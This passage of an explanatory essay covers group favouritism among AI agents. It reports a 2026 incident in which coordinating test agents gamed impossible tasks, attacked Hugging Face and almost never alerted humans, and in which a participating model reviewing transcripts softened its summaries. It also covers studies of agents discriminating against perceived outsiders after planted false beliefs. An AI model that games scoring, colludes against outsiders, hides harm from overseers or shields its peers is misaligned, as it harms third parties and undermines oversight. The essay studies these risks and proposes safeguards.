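Sellers that can recognise each other as honest can also agree to overcharge. Suppose the 90 honest sellers in the purchasing agent's market use signatures and records to shut out the ten impostors, and then all raise their prices by 0.8 points. Every seller still delivers, but the purchasing agent now gains 0.2 points per deal instead of 1, for a total of 18 points, compared with 50 when nobody could recognise anyone. Better recognition helps the members of an alliance but can leave outsiders worse off than they were without it.

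### Markers used to withhold help

In *Evil green beards* (2014), García, van Veelen and Traulsen model two things that help cooperators together, markers and a tendency for like to meet like. When this tendency is weak, the model produces the familiar cycles of cooperation and defection. When it is strong, cooperators could do well without markers, but if markers are available, agents use them to stop helping those who lack the right one.

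The payoffs used earlier show how this can happen. Helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the other agent 3. Suppose that half of all meetings pair like with like, the rest are random, and everyone helps everyone, so each agent averages 2 points. A rare newcomer then scores as follows:

| Newcomer | Meets its own kind | Meets an agent that helps everyone | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps nobody | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
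| Has a new marker and helps only those who share it | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The ordinary defector can't spread, because it gets less than 2 points, but the newcomer with the marker can. When its descendants make up half the population, they average 2.25 points and the agents that help everyone average 1.25. The population's average has dropped from 2 points to 1.75. Once everyone has the marker, they all help each other again. Agents that ignore markers then do just as well as the rest and may become common by chance, which lets a newcomer with a different marker spread.

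This calculation assumes that agents keep helping those who never help them, whereas a Bayesian Reciprocator would soon stop. Even so, the calculation suggests a different danger for a company whose agents mostly deal with copies of themselves. These agents may not need a label to cooperate, and a label could give them a reason to neglect the customers and suppliers who lack it.

Some markers also trigger harm. *The effect of cheats on siderophore diversity in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* notes that biologists have found both helping and harming green beards in organisms including bacteria, yeast, amoebae and lizards. The fire-ant workers, for example, harm queens without the b gene by killing them.

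### Generosity that evolves with hostility

Attacking outsiders is usually risky for the attacker, so it is less obvious how this behaviour could spread. One explanation is that generosity within groups and aggression between them may have evolved together, an idea that *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) traces to Darwin. The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles modelled it in 2007.

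*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which each individual has two separate traits. Altruists give something up for their group. Parochial individuals avoid peaceful dealings with other groups and provoke conflicts, while tolerant ones don't. Parochial altruists do worse than other members of their group, but they help it win wars. The model predicts long peaceful periods in which tolerant non-altruists are most common, and warlike periods in which parochial altruists are most common.

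A simplified example shows how a trait can decline within every group and still spread. Suppose one group of 100 has 60 parochial altruists and another group of 100 has 20, and that parochial altruists leave 10% fewer offspring than everyone else. After a peaceful generation, their share falls from 60% to about 57% in the first group, from 20% to about 18% in the second, and from 40% to 38% overall. But if the first group conquers the second and its offspring fill both territories, the overall share rises to 57%. On average, the overall share grows if such a conquest happens in more than about one generation in nine.

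Whether parochial altruism spreads depends heavily on how completely the winners replace the losers. If they replace only a tenth of the losing group, the overall share of parochial altruists ends up just below 40% even after a war. Parochial altruism then declines no matter how often the groups fight. *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation* describes models of this kind as relying on groups disappearing through conquest and assimilation.

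Whether early humans fought often enough is also uncertain. *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?* cites ethnographic research suggesting that war was a leading cause of death in foraging societies. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* says that researchers still debate how much conflict contributed to human cooperation, and that shared child-rearing and foraging are rival explanations. According to Böhm and colleagues, most scholars now find the genetic version of Choi and Bowles's model implausible. A cultural version, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or a few generations, avoids many of the objections.

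Böhm and colleagues tested parts of the cultural version in five studies with 1,121 people. They measured altruism by how participants divided money between themselves and a member of their own group, and parochialism by how they divided it between a member of their own group and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves. In one study, 193 supporters of two rival German football clubs could pay into a pool that benefited their own side and harmed the other. Both traits helped predict who paid in, as the model assumes, but together with age and gender they explained only 12% of the variation.

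The fans who were more generous to their own side also tended to be less biased against the other (a correlation of 0.46). Across all five studies, the largest share of results, 43%, came from people who were generous and treated both groups equally. Parochialism also varied with the out-group, which the researchers hadn't expected and existing models don't explain. War may still make both traits more common, but these results suggest that people can be good allies without being hostile to outsiders.

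A developer that keeps the highest-scoring team of software agents, and bases its next version on that team, sets up a contest between groups similar to one over territory. If the score ignores harm to outsiders, a team that gains at their expense can win.

### The agents that found each other

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. They were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found one another and started to cooperate. Roughly 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

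Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and called themselves a "collective" and each other "peers". One agent with little of its budget left gave its notes to another that had the same task and more budget left. The second agent then assigned work to others, which often passed parts of it on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the second agent.

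Some agents also volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

Agents that take orders from each other need to know who is giving them. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began signing their messages. At least 19 posted public keys that day, and they sent 429 signed messages. Some agents verified the signatures, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking it. No trusted organisation vouched for the keys.

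### Group loyalty or a shared problem?

About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and they had similar tasks. Copies tend to reason alike, so they could have reached the same plan without any group loyalty. Wijk and colleagues think this shared background may also explain how agents understood messages that seemed too cryptic to make sense. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so some may have treated a peer's request as an instruction.

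The reasons agents gave mostly fit this simpler explanation. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about how the test was scored, or access to the scoring program | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
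| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

The simpler explanation accounts less well for the sacrifices. The agents had the same kind of goal, but each was scored separately, and another agent's success didn't raise its score. An agent that cared only about passing would have used the group's discoveries and saved its own budget. Some agents gave up little, because they believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing. But agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some called this altruistic in their reasoning.

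We can't tell from the incident whether the agents would have refused the same help to agents outside the group. Tajfel's experiments detected favouritism by comparing how people treated members of their own group and outsiders. About 5% of the agents ran on a different OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so members didn't have to be exact copies of each other. A shared problem and a general readiness to help other agents would explain most of what happened, without any hostility towards outsiders.

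Hugging Face was still harmed. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one decided to continue because the task was impossible and "peers doing it". In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. Some thought reporting wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it, and others raised their concerns with the group.

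In one case, the group did protect an outsider. An agent asked the others for consent before emailing a real person to request access to data. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the first agent obeyed. An objection could therefore change what an agent did, but the outsiders had no way to object.

Such alliances may also be hard to spot as they form. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that some models with a shared hidden aim can identify each other in a channel that everyone can read.

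### A preference for AI-written offers

AI agents could also disadvantage people without forming an alliance. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave language models two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which item they would choose. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each model saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time.

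AI-written descriptions might simply be better, so 13 research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often each side chose the item with the AI-written description:

| Item | Writer | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
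| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap is largest for products, the case closest to the purchasing agent's. At a rate of 89%, a seller with an AI-written advertisement would get about eight times as many orders as one offering the same product in its own words. However, the models tested are old, and the human figures are rough because only six people judged each kind of item.

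Some models also tended to choose whichever description came first, which can hide part of a preference. Suppose a model picks the first description 80% of the time regardless of its content, and in the other 20% of cases picks the AI-written one 90% of the time. Since each description comes first equally often, the model picks the AI-written one 40% + 18% = 58% of the time, although its underlying preference is 90%.

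Laurito and colleagues didn't tell the models who had written each text, so the results show a preference for a style, not loyalty to other AI systems. They suggest that a model may rate an item more highly when its description is written in a familiar style, and warn that people may have to pay for AI writing help just to compete. To avoid this bias, the company could have a program reduce every offer to a standard list of price, features and delivery date before the purchasing agent sees it. Laurito and colleagues had GPT-4 extract such lists from the human advertisements, but didn't test whether having models choose from the lists would remove the bias.

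### When an agent doubts that its partner is human

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) told agents who their partners were. The experiment's 64 agents divided points between pairs of recipients, with nothing at stake for themselves. Sometimes the other group consisted of agents, and sometimes the researchers told the agents that it consisted entirely of humans, though no real people took part.

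Each agent chose one of 13 options. Option 7 treated both recipients equally, and lower numbers increasingly favoured the agent's own group. In one version, option 7 gave both recipients 12 points, while option 1 gave the in-group member 18 and the outsider 6. The versions differed in how much the outsider lost for each point the in-group member gained. The researchers then planted a false belief that the partners weren't really human, in the agent's description of its role, in its stored notes, or in both. The table shows the average option chosen:

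| What the agent believed about the other group | Outsider loses 2 per point | Loses 1 | Loses ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are agents | 4.7 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| They are humans | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| False belief in role description | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| False belief in notes | 6.3 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| False belief in both | 6.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| False belief in both, with protection | 6.9 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

In the middle column, agents gave their own group about 15 points and other agents about 9. When they believed the others were human, the split was almost even. When the false belief was in both places, the split became roughly 16 to 8, slightly worse for the others than when they were agents. When the false belief was only in the role description, it had a much weaker effect, which faded over time.

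The paper's title overstates its results. The agents discriminated against people they had mistaken for agents, but they didn't favour their own group when they were confident that the others were human. Wang and colleagues think that models absorb favouritism from human writing and also learn a separate norm of treating humans fairly. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) offers some support for the first part. It had 77 models complete sentences such as "We are…", and nearly all those without further training to follow instructions or match human preferences showed in-group favouritism and out-group hostility. Only some of the models with such training did.

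If fair treatment depends on looking human, a person who writes through an AI assistant, or poses as an agent as people did on Moltbook, could lose it. Programs would also have a reason to claim to be human. These agents gave up nothing by showing favouritism, and in Chen's experiments favouritism shrank when the giver had to give something up.

### What could protect outsiders

The protection in the last row of the table has the most direct evidence. Wang and colleagues kept a separate, verified record of who was human and stopped unverified claims about this from entering the agent's notes. This removed the detectable favouritism even when the false belief had been planted in both places. The trial was small, and the protection works only if someone can establish who is human. A company could avoid that problem by requiring its agents to treat everyone outside the team fairly, but the experiment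 didn't test such a rule.

Mixing different models in a team is a less certain remedy. Identical copies are likely to make the same mistakes, as 95% of the agents in the July incident may have done. But different models can also share a bias or a reason to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol joined the same alliance as those agents, and all five models that Laurito and colleagues tested, from four developers, preferred AI-written product descriptions overall. Mixed teams can also split into factions if agents see each other's model names.

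Agents also need a clear responsibility to people outside the group. In the July incident, some agents said that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. A company can fix both problems by telling each agent which harms to report, giving it a way to reach a person, and letting it stop work while it waits for an answer. It should also let agents report that a task is impossible without penalty, since impossible tasks led many of the agents to look for ways to cheat. The incident suggests that these measures are sensible, but there was no comparison group of agents that had them. A company could test them by staging a harmful plan among its agents and counting how many report it.

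Whoever checks the agents should be independent of them. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. A model that had no part in the work would be a better first reader, and people should check a random sample of the original records as well as the cases it flags. For the purchasing agent, those records should include complaints from sellers it turned away, who are the outsiders most likely to notice unfair treatment.
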